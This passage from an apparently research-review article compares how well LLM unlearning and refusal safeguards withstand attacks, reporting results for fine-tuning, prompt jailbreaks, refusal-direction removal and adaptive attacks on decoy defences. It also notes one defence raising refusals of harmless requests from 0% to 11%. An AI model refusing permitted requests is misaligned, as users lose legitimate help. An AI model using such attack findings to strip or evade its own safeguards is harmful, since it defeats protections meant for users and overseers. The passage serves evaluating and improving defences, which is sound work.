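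They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combined scores that reproduce most of the variation in a table. Three scores accounted for 89% of the variation. One would have been nearly enough if durability were a single property, and almost 11 would have been needed if the attacks all tested unrelated properties.

The attacks divided mainly into fine-tuning on biology texts and everything else. Fine-tuning on unrelated text behaved more like some of the prompt attacks, and its success helped predict theirs. The ranking of unlearning methods still depended on the attack. The table gives the highest accuracy on hazardous biology questions that each type of attack achieved against three of the unlearning methods.

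| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting (Circuit Breakers) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |

Rerouting and RMU started at the same level, but rerouting resisted prompts better and RMU resisted tampering better. Gradient difference appears to resist prompts well, but the model trained with it often produced text that wasn't fluent.

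The figure of three is only a rough guide. Most of the 65 models were checkpoints from the same eight training runs, and all came from one original model. The analysis also gives more weight to attacks whose results vary widely. Che and colleagues repeated it for refusal and found that three scores explained 96% of the variation, but with only nine models, a small number of scores was likely to explain most of it.

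The link between resistance to harmless fine-tuning and resistance to prompt attacks may not hold for every method, either. The probe-guided Llama resisted both jailbreaks but lost its safety after harmless fine-tuning.

In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Against private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, it did so in 60 of the 65. A model that survives adversarial fine-tuning will therefore probably survive prompt attacks too, but very few models survive fine-tuning. Sixteen or fewer fine-tuning updates undid every unlearning method that had preserved the model's general ability.

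### Could broader training cover several tests?

One reply to these results is that each safeguard failed mainly against attacks missing from its training, so developers should train against more attacks. The most direct evidence for this is the combination of TAR and ART, which resisted fine-tuning slightly better than TAR alone and direction removal almost as well as ART alone.

Training against one attack can help against another. When Brugere and colleagues left out the part of their training that uses compliant openings, harmfulness under direction removal rose from 0.05 to 0.27 on a Qwen model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that sharpness-aware training, which Fan and colleagues used to slow relearning, also makes models more resistant to jailbreaks. Both methods seem to give the model a wider safety margin, which could help against many attacks.

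The combination of TAR and ART still left success rates of 43% and 67%. ART also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11% on a small Gemma model. Training against one attack can also fail against similar attacks. ReFAT trains models to keep refusing when their refusal direction is missing, yet in Brugere and colleagues' comparison, models trained with it had an average harmfulness of 0.59 under attack, compared with 0.50 for untreated models. Brugere and colleagues were promoting a rival method and ran ReFAT at its default settings, so the comparison may understate ReFAT's effectiveness.

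An attacker can also adapt after seeing the safeguard. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites a method that plants a decoy for the attacker to remove in place of the real refusal direction. When the attacker computed the direction again on the protected model, the attack's success rate returned to 65%.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, gives little evidence that existing adversarial training protects against many attacks. It tested 21 open models against nine attacks, searching for the best settings each time. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added safeguards, including TAR, ReFAT and latent adversarial training. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale while lowering the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth.

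None of those five models was trained against the whole range of attacks, so the result doesn't rule out that a broader combination of training might work. To test this properly, researchers would need to hold back some attacks from training and let the attacker adapt to the finished model. They would also need to compare it with a model given the same amount of ordinary safety training, because any extra safety training might improve resistance by itself.
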